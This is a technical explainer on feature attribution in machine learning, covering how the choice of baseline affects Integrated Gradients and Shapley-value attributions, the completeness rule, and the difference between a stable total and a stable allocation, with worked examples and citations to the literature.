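# Baseline Dependence and Sum Stability in Feature Attribution

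## Attributions, baselines and the rule that attributions must add up

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It assigns a number to each part of the input, called a feature. The number is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. Features can be entries such as age or blood pressure in a medical record, pixels in a photograph, or tokens in a sentence (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). Engineers use the numbers to find faults in a model. A doctor might use them to see which region of a retinal scan led a model to report disease.

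An output can increase or decrease only relative to a reference point, which many common attribution methods make explicit. The user supplies a second input, called the baseline, and the method explains why the model's output at the input of interest differs from its output at the baseline. The model does not determine which baseline to use, and two sensible choices can lead to different explanations of the same prediction.

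Present usage comes largely from two papers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up a model's gradients between the baseline and the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Both methods are still in everyday use. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on models that predict deaths, lengths of stay and a complication of diabetes from hospital records. Both methods beat a random ranking of the features in all nine combinations of model and task.

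### Model, input and baseline

Let f be the model, a function that takes n features and returns one number. For a regression model, that number is the predicted quantity. A classifier produces a score for every class, so the user picks a class and explains its score, normally the raw score (the logit) before a softmax or sigmoid converts it into a probability. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines f this way.

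*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, gives an example that shows why it is better to explain the raw score than the probability. Suppose the raw score is x₁ + x₂, a sigmoid turns it into a probability, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At the input (50, 0), the probability is practically 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is still practically 1, but the two features split the increase and get 0.25 each, so the attribution of x₁ has halved even though its value has doubled. If we explain the raw score instead, x₁ gets 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

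Write the input as x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the baseline as x' = (x'₁, …, x'ₙ). An attribution φᵢ is a signed number giving feature i's contribution to one prediction, and a method returns a vector of them, one per feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, define a baseline attribution method as any function that takes an input, a baseline and a model and returns such a vector. That is a very loose definition, as they point out, and it lets in functions that track nothing of interest. Hence the further requirements, or axioms, that fill this literature. (Some methods, plain gradients among them, have no explicit baseline at all.)

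There is less agreement about what a baseline should represent. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the way people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. For image classifiers they use a black image, which contains no objects. They want the model's score at the baseline to be near zero, and they also want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal. They add the second requirement because a picture of a microscope, distorted by a tiny, carefully designed amount, could score zero for "elephant". Attributions measured from that picture would reflect oddities of the distorted baseline as well as features of the input.

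Text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for pictures. One substitute is the padding token, a filler used to bring short texts up to a common length. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take in both text and pictures, replaces the user's words with padding tokens and the picture with a black image. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to using padding as a baseline for autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, because these models never learned to treat padding as an absence of information. The paper uses a mask token instead, because its model was trained on many examples in which mask tokens replaced words. The objection seems right, since whether a model treats a filler as an absence of information depends on its training.

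A medical record cannot be blank in the same way, since everybody has an age, so the usual baseline is some kind of average patient. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) explains a model of falls among people over 50 in south-east Scotland. For groups of patients, it uses the group's average for each feature as the reference point. An average patient is a comparison case rather than a blank input, and the attributions show which of a patient's features move the prediction away from the typical one.

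Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they chose a baseline with the background frequencies of the four letters. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, fit the baseline to the person who will read the explanation. For example, a rejected loan applicant could finish high school but cannot become younger, so the baseline can keep the applicant's age and differ only in features the applicant could change. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the whole difference is attributed to those changeable features. No default baseline suits all these purposes, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns that neither the zero vector nor the mean vector is always a good choice.

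### Completeness

Completeness is the rule that the attributions sum to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n = f(x) - f(x')$$

The rule has several names. It is "completeness" in the IG paper, Shrikumar and colleagues call it "summation-to-delta", and writers from game theory call it "efficiency". Lundberg and Lee use "local accuracy" for a version that moves the second output to the other side of the equation, so that a constant φ₀ plus the attributions equals f(x). In their notation, x' is a list of zeros and ones recording which features are present, not a baseline. Sarpong and Commey treat all of these as one property and consider it the nearest thing the field has to a universal target.

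The constant φ₀, the base value, is the model's output at the baseline, f(x'), or its average over a distribution of baselines if the method averages. The total is the sum of the attributions over all input features, without the base value. Base value plus total equals f(x) whatever the baseline, so checking only that the explanation "adds up to the prediction" will not reveal a change in the total. The terms are also easy to confuse. In *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning and non-machine learning*, a patient's SHAP values and the model's "baseline value" together give the prediction. That "baseline value" is the mean prediction, so it is a base value, which is an output, whereas a baseline is an input.

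Completeness gives attributions a unit of measurement. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain, an attribution of 2 means that the feature accounts for 2 units of the change from f(x') to f(x), and the sign gives the direction. This matters most when people use the model's score as a quantity, for instance to set an insurance premium, and less when they only want the top label. One of the IG paper's applications is a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. There, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. Such percentages require attributions that add up to a known amount. Because these are percentages of the score itself, the model's output at the baseline must also be close to zero.

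The rule does not determine the allocation, which is how the total is divided among the features. If the outputs differ by 5 and there are two features, then the attributions (6, −1), (2.5, 2.5) and (0, 5) are all complete.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes as feature i changes slightly. Taken at the input alone, it makes a poor attribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues show why with a model of one feature. Its output climbs in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output has changed by 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, and an attribution based on it would be zero as well. IG gets round this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline:

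$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here gᵢ(α) is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x' + α(x − x'). The variable α marks a position on the straight line from baseline to input: that point is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The integral is feature i's average gradient along that line, and the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is the distance the feature travels. In the one-feature model the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the attribution is 1, as completeness requires. In general:

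- By the chain rule, the derivative of f(x' + α(x − x')) with respect to α is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x') on the left and the sum of the IG attributions on the right.

The argument assumes that the model is continuous and has a well-behaved gradient at almost every point on the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this can fail with the function max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers. It has no gradient anywhere on the line from baseline (0, 0) to input (1, 1), so IG has no value there. In practice, a computer also replaces the integral with a finite sum. The IG paper reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the attributions within 5% of the right answer. Fan and colleagues used 50 steps, while *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used only 8, which is below that range.

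The baseline Shapley value needs no gradients. Start at the baseline, switch the features one at a time to their input values, and note how much the output changes at each switch. The change that comes with feature i may depend on which features have already switched, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take feature i's average change. Sundararajan and Najmi, who gave the method its name, write it as a sum over sets of features:

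$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$$

N is the set of all n features, S is any set of them that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The quantity v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their input values and all the others have their baseline values, so the bracket is the change from switching feature i just after the members of S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Completeness again takes two lines:

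- In any one order the output starts at f(x') and finishes at f(x), so the successive changes sum to f(x) − f(x').
- Every order gives this same sum, and therefore so does the average over orders.

SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, keeps the weights and changes v(S) to the model's expected output given the features in S.

Two complete methods can use the same baseline and still allocate the change in output differently. For (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), IG gives 180 and 36, while the baseline Shapley value gives 170 and 46; both pairs sum to 216. The difference is sharper for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. With the same baseline and input (1, 3), IG assigns the entire change of 1 to x₁, while the baseline Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5 for this function at (5, 1), but these are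 mistaken, since their own formula gives 1/2 each.

### A linear example

The methods agree on linear models, so a linear model is convenient for isolating the effect of the baseline. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 outputs 6 − 1 + 3 = 8 at the input x = (3, 1) and 3 at the baseline (0, 0).

For IG, the gradient is 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂ at every point, so the attributions are 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1. For the baseline Shapley value, the features can be switched in two orders. Switching x₁ first takes the output from 3 to 9, and switching x₂ then takes it to 8. Switching x₂ first takes the output from 3 to 2, and switching x₁ then takes it to 8. In both orders, x₁ adds 6 and x₂ subtracts 1. Both methods therefore give the allocation (6, −1). Its total is 5, and adding the base value of 3 gives the prediction of 8.

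The base value here equals the model's constant term, 3, because the baseline is zero. Lundberg and Lee state that the base value of any linear model is its constant term, even though their attributions measure each feature from its mean. With that base value, the attributions add up to the model's output only if the feature means, multiplied by their coefficients, sum to zero, as they do when every feature has mean zero.

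### Two questions about changing the baseline

Changing only the baseline, with the model and input fixed, can change the total of the attributions, how that total is allocated among the features, or both. This report uses "sum stability" as a working term for how little the total changes, since the literature seems to have no established name for it. "Allocation stability" is the corresponding term for how little the individual attributions, their signs and their ranking change.

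*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a language model's output was 1.12 on a baseline of 100 padding tokens and 0.07 on a baseline of 100 mask tokens. Complete attributions for the same 100-token text would therefore sum to 1.05 less with the padding baseline than with the mask baseline. Some ways of presenting attributions hide this difference. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* divides the absolute value of each token's attribution by the sum of all the absolute values, so the shares always add up to 1.

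The allocation matters to anyone who compares attributions across groups. Yan and colleagues split their patients by age and found a new reference point for each age group. They read differences between the groups' attributions, for stroke and antipsychotic drugs among others, as signs that age alters the effect of these factors. It may well do so, but the attributions can also differ because the reference points differ, even in a model where age doesn't alter any factor's effect.

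## Why the total changes when the baseline changes

Completeness alone determines how much the total changes. Keep the model f and the input x fixed, and write T(x') for the total of the attributions measured from baseline x'. Completeness gives T(x') = f(x) − f(x'), and for a second baseline x'' it gives T(x'') = f(x) − f(x''). Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$T(x'') - T(x') = f(x') - f(x'')$$

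If the model's output is higher at the new baseline, the total is lower by the same amount. In the earlier linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 with input (3, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises the baseline output from 3 to 7, so the total falls by 4, from 5 to 1. Because x₁ now changes only from 2 to 3, its attribution falls from 6 to 2, while the attribution for x₂ stays at −1, and the two sum to 1.

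The input x does not appear in the identity, so a new baseline shifts the total of every prediction by the same amount. If a bank replaces the single baseline it uses for all its loan applicants with another, an applicant whose total was 2 higher than someone else's will still have a total 2 higher.

The change in the total doesn't depend on which complete attribution method we use, either. IG follows a straight line from baseline to input, but *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) notes that any other path between the same two points also gives complete attributions. The baseline Shapley value gives every order of switching the features equal weight, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) explains that any other set of probabilities over the orders leaves the sum unchanged. All these methods have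 the same total at each baseline, and hence the same sum stability, which depends only on the model and the two baselines. We therefore can't use sum stability to judge which method is best.

This holds for exactly complete attributions. Computed attributions usually have a completeness residual, r(x') for baseline x', so the computed total changes by f(x') − f(x'') + r(x'') − r(x') when the baseline changes from x' to x''. Two implementations of IG can give different values for this change only if their residuals differ.

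If a method is incomplete by design, its total can change even when the model's output at the baseline does not. Sarpong and Commey use the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) as a running example. Suppose a method gives each feature the drop in output when that feature alone returns to its baseline value. With baseline (0, 0), each drop is 1, so the total is 2, although the output changes by only 1 between the baseline and the input. With baseline (1, 0), x₁ is already at its baseline value and gets 0, x₂ gets 1, and the total is 1. The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so a complete method's total would be 1 in both cases.

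### How far the total can move

A Lipschitz constant of f is a number L such that the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Applied to two baselines, it limits the change in the total:

$$|T(x'') - T(x')| = |f(x') - f(x'')| \le L\,\lVert x' - x''\rVert$$

For the linear model, the smallest such L under Euclidean distance is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0) are 2 apart, so the total can change by at most about 4.47, and it changes by 4. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, −1), a distance of √5, changes the total by the maximum possible for that distance. The output at the baseline rises by 5, and the total falls to 0.

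The bound is most useful when the two baselines are close together and the model has no steep regions, for example when two hospitals calculate slightly different average patients. For a classifier it can be very loose. Salek and Enguehard trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points, and its output was almost flat everywhere except at the boundary between the classes. L has to cover the steepest part of the model. It therefore allows a large change between two baselines deep inside one cluster, where the total would barely move. Two baselines a short distance apart on opposite sides of the boundary could change the total by nearly the full range of the output. (If the output is a probability, that range gives a cruder bound for free: the total can never change by more than 1.)

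Lipschitz constants can also bound a completeness residual. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) assigns attributions to concepts instead of input features, and uses a reconstruction that may not match the original model perfectly. If the reconstruction error and the Lipschitz constant are both small, the attributions nearly recover the original output.

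### Attributions plus base value

Adding the base value to the total hides all of this movement. Here is the linear model at the input (3, 1) with four baselines, the last of them absurd:

| Baseline | Base value | Attributions | Total | Base value + total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | (6, −1) | 5 | 8 |
| (2, 0) | 7 | (2, −1) | 1 | 8 |
| (2, −1) | 8 | (2, −2) | 0 | 8 |
| (100, 0) | 203 | (−194, −1) | −195 | 8 |

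The last column is constant because f(x') is added as the base value and subtracted within the total. This cancellation happens for any baseline, so it is not evidence that the baseline is sensible.

The fact that the attributions and base value add up to the prediction may not be evidence that the attributions are accurate. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by regression, runs the model on a sample of feature combinations. Sarpong and Commey explain that it imposes the values of two combinations, the one with no features and the one with all of them, as hard constraints. The sum therefore matches the prediction even if the sample is too small to estimate any single attribution well.

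Loose wording adds to the confusion. In Shapley's original theorem, a group with no members earns nothing, so the players divide everything the full group earns. A model, however, usually has a nonzero output even when no features are "present". In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) subtract the model's average output so that the empty set is worth 0, as the theorem requires. But in their introduction they say the attributions sum to the original prediction, which is true only if the average output is zero.

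An example from Il Idrissi and colleagues shows how the sum of the Shapley values depends on the value of the empty set. Their model is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. They give two sets of Shapley values for the same prediction, each based on a different definition of the value assigned to a subset of features when the others are missing. The first set sums to f(x) − ρ and the second to f(x). The sums differ by ρ, the model's average output, because the first definition assigns that value to the empty set and the second doesn't. The paper's method requires the value of the full set to equal the quantity being explained, but places no such condition on the value of the empty set, which is the baseline.

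### Completeness without a baseline

It would be convenient to require the attributions to sum to f(x) itself and do away with the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that this is impossible for a method that also gives zero to every feature the model ignores. The proof takes a few lines:

- Let the model output the same number c for every input, with c not equal to 0.
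- No feature affects the output, so every attribution is zero and the total is 0.
- The total must also equal the output, c, which is a contradiction.

With a baseline the problem disappears, because f(x) − f(x') = c − c = 0.

The proof needs the method to cover at least one nonzero constant model, and some families of models contain none. One is the family of ReLU networks without bias terms. A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, and a bias term is a constant added inside a layer. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and more generally f(tx) = t f(x) for any positive t. Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives

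$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x)$$

wherever the gradient exists. So each feature's value times its gradient is an attribution that sums to the prediction, gives zero to ignored features and mentions no baseline. But such a network also outputs 0 when every feature is 0, so f(x) is the same number as f(x) − f(0). The zero vector is still the baseline, and it has merely become invisible. Sarpong and Commey blur a similar point when they describe layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. They state that its attributions sum to f(x), and then that they sum to f(x) − f(x') like those of IG. Both statements can be true only where f(x') = 0.

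Giving up the rule about ignored features also avoids the contradiction, but it has a serious drawback, because features that don't affect the prediction can then get credit for it. In the linear example, we could split the constant 3 equally, so that the attributions (6, −1) become (7.5, 0.5) and sum to the prediction of 8. If both coefficients were zero, this split would still give each feature 1.5.

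A third option is to assign the constant to something other than a feature. SHAP does this with its base value, and *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) gives scores to bias terms. That paper's proof of completeness still uses the output of a bias-free version of the model at a reference input.

The argument shows only that completeness needs a reference output, which need not come from a single baseline input. Suppose the attributions sum to f(x) − b. If the model always outputs c, they must sum to 0, so b must equal c. The output at a baseline meets this condition, and so do the mean and median outputs over a dataset. The proof works with any of them, and they can give different totals.

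Taimeskhanov and Garreau see the contradiction as a sign that the usual axioms are too rigid, and they drop both completeness and the rule about ignored features. In their two-feature illustration, with inputs between 0 and 1, each feature's attribution is the model's output averaged over all values of the other feature. This needs no baseline input. But if a model always outputs 3, each feature's attribution is 3 and the total is 6, so the total no longer measures the prediction or a change in it.

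### Whether completeness is needed

Not everyone thinks attribution methods need completeness. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post from an AI safety organisation, recommends IG for measuring how strongly the units in one layer of a network affect those in the next, and lists completeness among the properties an attribution method should have. A reader who was "not very confident" commented that completeness doesn't seem like something we need or want, and that no sensible method achieves it. A co-author replied, also tentatively, that completeness keeps attributions properly normalized, and that numbers hardly seem to be attributions if nothing bounds them.

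Kwon and Zou argue that a user who wants only a ranking of the features doesn't need completeness, because multiplying every attribution by the same positive constant changes the sum but not the ranking. Their method, WeightedSHAP, gives up completeness so that it can weight a feature's contributions differently depending on how many other features are already present. To score a ranking, they reveal the features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and add up the gaps between the expected prediction and the actual one after each step. WeightedSHAP scored better than the Shapley value on several real datasets. In their two-feature linear examples, the Shapley value ranked the less informative feature first for some inputs, and did so more often when the features were strongly correlated.

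This is good evidence against weighting all the contributions equally, but hardly any evidence against completeness, because the score depends only on the ranking. Rescaling WeightedSHAP's attributions to sum to the right total would not change the score, provided their original sum is nonzero and has the same sign as that total.

One weakness in the author's reply about normalization is that completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so individual attributions can be very large if they cancel, as 105 and −100 do for an output change of 5. Salek and Enguehard therefore propose also requiring the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute change in output. This would bound every attribution, but it would also rule out attributions of opposite signs, even when features do push the output in opposite directions. In the linear example, x₁ raises the output by 6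 and x₂ lowers it by 1, so the absolute values sum to 7 while the output changes by 5.

The linear example is a counterexample to Salek and Enguehard's claim that their version of IG, which follows a specially chosen path, always satisfies the new rule. The gradients of a linear model are the same everywhere, so every path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) gives (6, −1).

When Apollo Research combines attributions across a dataset, it squares them, sums over the examples and takes the square root, partly because positive and negative attributions had cancelled in other schemes. The results no longer satisfy completeness, but Apollo Research reports that they seem to work in practice.

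Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Feature Importance*. They see no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The model x₁x₂ supports their objection. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, yet completeness requires the two attributions to sum to 1. Completeness does at least give the value of 7.2 a unit, which is the unit of the model's output.

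Il Idrissi and colleagues consider completeness the one critical axiom because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study, whereas the other Shapley axioms only govern how to summarize that quantity. That seems right where the amounts matter, as with insurance premiums, but it is much less persuasive for finding the three most influential words in a sentence.

Attributions can be complete and still be unreliable guides to a model's behaviour. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and treat non-interacting features separately, including SHAP and IG. They prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, such attributions alone cannot guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at predicting how the model would respond to a changed input. That guarantee requires strong extra assumptions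 about the data or the training.

### Baselines inside a network

The baseline causes a further problem when researchers attribute each layer of a network to the layer before it. Apollo Research considered using each layer's average activation as its baseline, and noticed that the sums then don't match from one layer to the next.

A single ReLU shows this. Let its input a be −1 or 1 with equal probability, so its output h is 0 or 1. The mean of a is 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, but the mean of h is 0.5. With the mean of a as the baseline, the attributions from h back to a total 1 − 0 = 1 when a = 1, but h is only 0.5 above its mean. When a = −1, the attributions total 0, but h is 0.5 below its mean. In both cases, the total is 0.5 larger than h's difference from its mean.

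In general, let F be the function that takes one layer's activations to an activation in the next. Complete attributions measured from the mean of a sum to F(a) − F(mean of a), while the next layer measures its activation from the mean of F(a). The discrepancy is

$$\text{mean of } F(a) - F(\text{mean of } a)$$

This is again the identity for a change of baseline, with the two reference outputs in place of f(x'') and f(x'). It is zero if F is linear and generally nonzero otherwise.

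Because of this mismatch, the total attribution for the same output can differ between layers. If a last layer outputs y = 4h, then y is 4 when a = 1. With the mean of h as the baseline, the attribution to h is 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. With the mean of a as the baseline, the attribution to a, one layer earlier, is 4 − 0 = 4.

Using zero as the baseline in every layer works for this ReLU, but not in general. A sigmoid, for instance, outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so zero in one layer does not produce zero in the next. It is also unclear whether biases should be zero at the baseline. Apollo Research concludes that it has no principled way to choose.

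The sums match if we choose a baseline only at the input, run it through the network, and use the activations it produces as the baselines for later layers. To compare with an average, we do this for each baseline separately and then average the attributions. In the example, the baselines are −1 and 1. For a = 1, h changes by 1 relative to the first baseline and by 0 relative to the second. These changes average 0.5, the amount by which h exceeds its mean. For y, the average change is 2 at both layers. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states the general result that, with random baselines, the total is f(x) minus the mean output at the baselines.

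Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, used this procedure to correct DeepSHAP, a fast way of approximating SHAP values for neural networks that originally used the average input as its only baseline. They proved that averaging the Shapley values from individual baselines gives the correct Shapley values for the whole set, if missing features take their values from those baselines regardless of the features that remain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extended the method to chains of separate models, such as a credit score that feeds into a bank's own lending model, and kept the attributions complete at every link. The correction takes more computation because the method compares the input with every baseline. For their image classifier, they used 1,000 training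 images as baselines instead of a single black image.

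## Why individual attributions can change when the total does not

In the linear model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3, the attributions at the input (3, 1) are (6, −1) from the baseline (0, 0) and (4, +1) from the baseline (1, 2). The model outputs 8 at the input and 3 at both baselines, so the total is 5 either way, but the second feature's attribution changes sign.

The model is the same under both baselines, and its coefficient for x₂ is −1 everywhere. Increasing x₂ from a baseline of 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, while decreasing it from a baseline of 2 to 1 raises the output by 1.

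Every baseline of the form (t, 2t) has an output of 3 and gives attributions of (6 − 2t, 2t − 1), which sum to 5 for any t. At t = 3, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets all 5. At t = 10, the attributions are (−14, 19). Individual attributions can therefore change without limit even when their sum stays exactly the same. With more features, the baseline can vary in more ways, because fixing its output imposes only one condition on all the baseline values together. With 1,000 features, this typically leaves 999 directions in which the baseline can move.

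### What interactions add

A linear model is additive, meaning its output is a constant plus a separate function gᵢ(xᵢ) of each feature. For any additive model, IG and the baseline Shapley value both give feature i the attribution gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x'ᵢ), so an attribution can change only if that feature's own baseline value changes, as both features' baseline values did in the example.

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. The simplest case is the product f = x₁x₂. At the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives the attributions (1/2, 1/2), and the baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1). The model outputs 0 at both baselines, so both totals are 1. The baseline value of x₂ was 0 each time, yet the attribution of x₂ doubled. The general formulas show why:

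$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = (x_2 - x'_2)\,\frac{x_1 + x'_1}{2}$$

Each attribution is the change in that feature from its baseline to its input value, multiplied by the midpoint of the other feature's baseline and input values. Changing the baseline of x₁ shifts the midpoint used for x₂, which changes the attribution of x₂ and can flip its sign. For example, with the baseline (−3, 0), where the output is again 0, the attributions are (2, −1).

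These formulas hold for both IG and the baseline Shapley value. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* proves that the two methods agree on additive models, on products in which each feature appears once, and on sums of these. They differ on x₁x₂². At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the baseline Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2), because it changes x₂ from 0 to 1 in one step and the square makes no difference. IG gives (1/3, 2/3), because x₂ supplies two of the three factors that grow along the line. With baseline (1, 0), both methods give (0, 1). The same change of baseline therefore lowers x₁'s attribution by 1/2 under the baseline Shapley value and by 1/3 under IG. Unlike sum stability, allocation stability depends on which complete method we use.

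It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The same paper fitted ReLU networks to simulated data from an additive function, for which the baseline Shapley value and IG should agree exactly. The two methods disagreed slightly on the fitted networks, presumably because the networks had learned some interactions. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (2026) treats the methods as two ends of a family with an adjustable step size, where a step of one gives the baseline Shapley value and a step equal to the number of features gives IG.

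The same reasoning applies to the path between the baseline and the input. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows that, with both endpoints fixed, bending the path can change how the total is divided among features only if the features interact.

### Features that equal their baseline value

With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ had an attribution of zero in the product model, even though lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The attribution is zero because x₁ already has its baseline value. IG multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which is zero here, and the baseline Shapley value switches the feature to the value it already has. Kavak and Wachinger point out that any path on which features never reverse direction also gives such a feature zero attribution, because a feature that starts and ends at the same value cannot move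 in between. A path that lets the feature move away and return can give it a nonzero attribution.

In images, this is the black-pixel problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) applied IG to the image classifier Inception V4 with a black baseline, and the black parts of a killer whale did not stand out in the attributions. Another solid colour moves the problem to pixels of that colour. With a random-noise baseline, it affects scattered pixels that match the noise by chance. The bias also affects methods and tests that "remove" pixels by painting them black. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues note that explanations tuned to such tests often leave out important dark objects, such as a dark dog.

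In a made-up image of two pixels, changing the baseline can completely reverse the allocation. The model measures contrast, f = |x₁ − x₂|, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the input is one black pixel and one white pixel, (0, 1). An all-black baseline and an all-white baseline both have zero contrast, so the attributions sum to 1 either way. They are (0, 1) with the black baseline, which gives everything to the white pixel, and (1, 0) with the white baseline, which gives everything to the black pixel, even though the contrast depends on both.

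Giving zero attribution to a feature at its baseline value makes sense only where that value means the feature is absent, as a padding token might. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* accepts that missing features should get no credit, but gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zeros baseline, blood sugar gets no attribution for the patient's high predicted risk, even though a level of 0 is a medical finding. A black baseline for images has the same problem, because black is a colour and a black pixel isn't missing.

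In the blood-sugar example, changing the baseline usually changes the total as well. In an additive model, the base value already includes the risk from a blood sugar level of 0. A baseline with normal blood sugar would have a lower predicted risk, so the total would be larger. In the two-pixel example, the total stays the same, so checking it would not reveal that the individual attributions had changed.

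### The inputs between baseline and input

IG averages gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, so the attributions can change if a new baseline gives a line with different gradients. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), x₁ is smaller all along the line from (0, 0), so IG gives (1, 0). The baseline (3, 0) also has an output of 0, but x₂ is smaller for the first 60% of the line from there, and the output rises with it from 0 to 1.8. Then x₁ becomes smaller, and the output falls with it from 1.8 to 1. The attributions are therefore (−0.8, 1.8), and the total is still 1.

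The baseline Shapley value evaluates the model at points that take some features from the baseline and the rest from the input, rather than along a line between the two. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). With a baseline of (3, 0), they are (−1, 2), largely because one of the mixed points is now (3, 3), where the output is 3, higher than at either the baseline or the input.

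Points on the line may also be off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph at a tenth of its normal brightness, and a model's gradients may mean little there. Several research groups have therefore replaced the straight line with a curved path of more realistic images, produced by an image-generating model. Kavak and Wachinger tested whether the curve helps by straightening these paths while keeping both endpoints. Since the endpoints fix the total, any change in quality had to come from how the total was divided among the features. They ran 48 comparisons for each of two generators, covering several datasets, classifiers and quality measures. With a diffusion model, the straight line did significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. With the other generator, PixelDiT, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. Off-distribution points may well distort IG, but these curved paths do not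 reliably improve the attributions.

The line also matters because an output can saturate, meaning that it stops responding to further change in the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4 along the line from the baseline to a photograph. The output rises early and then stays nearly flat. If gradients vanish on the flat stretch, the attributions come almost entirely from images near the baseline, and choosing another baseline changes which images those are.

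In real image classifiers, attributions from the part of the path where the output barely changes can be large even though their sum is small. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) splits the line from baseline to input at the point where the output has made 90% of its total change. For the classifier Inception-v3, that point came on average 28% of the way along. By completeness, the attributions from the remaining stretch sum to only 10% of the total, but as a vector they were on average about 2.5 times as large as those from the first stretch. Individual gradients on the remaining stretch had opposite signs and cancelled in the sum, as when one pixel adds 10 and another subtracts 10.

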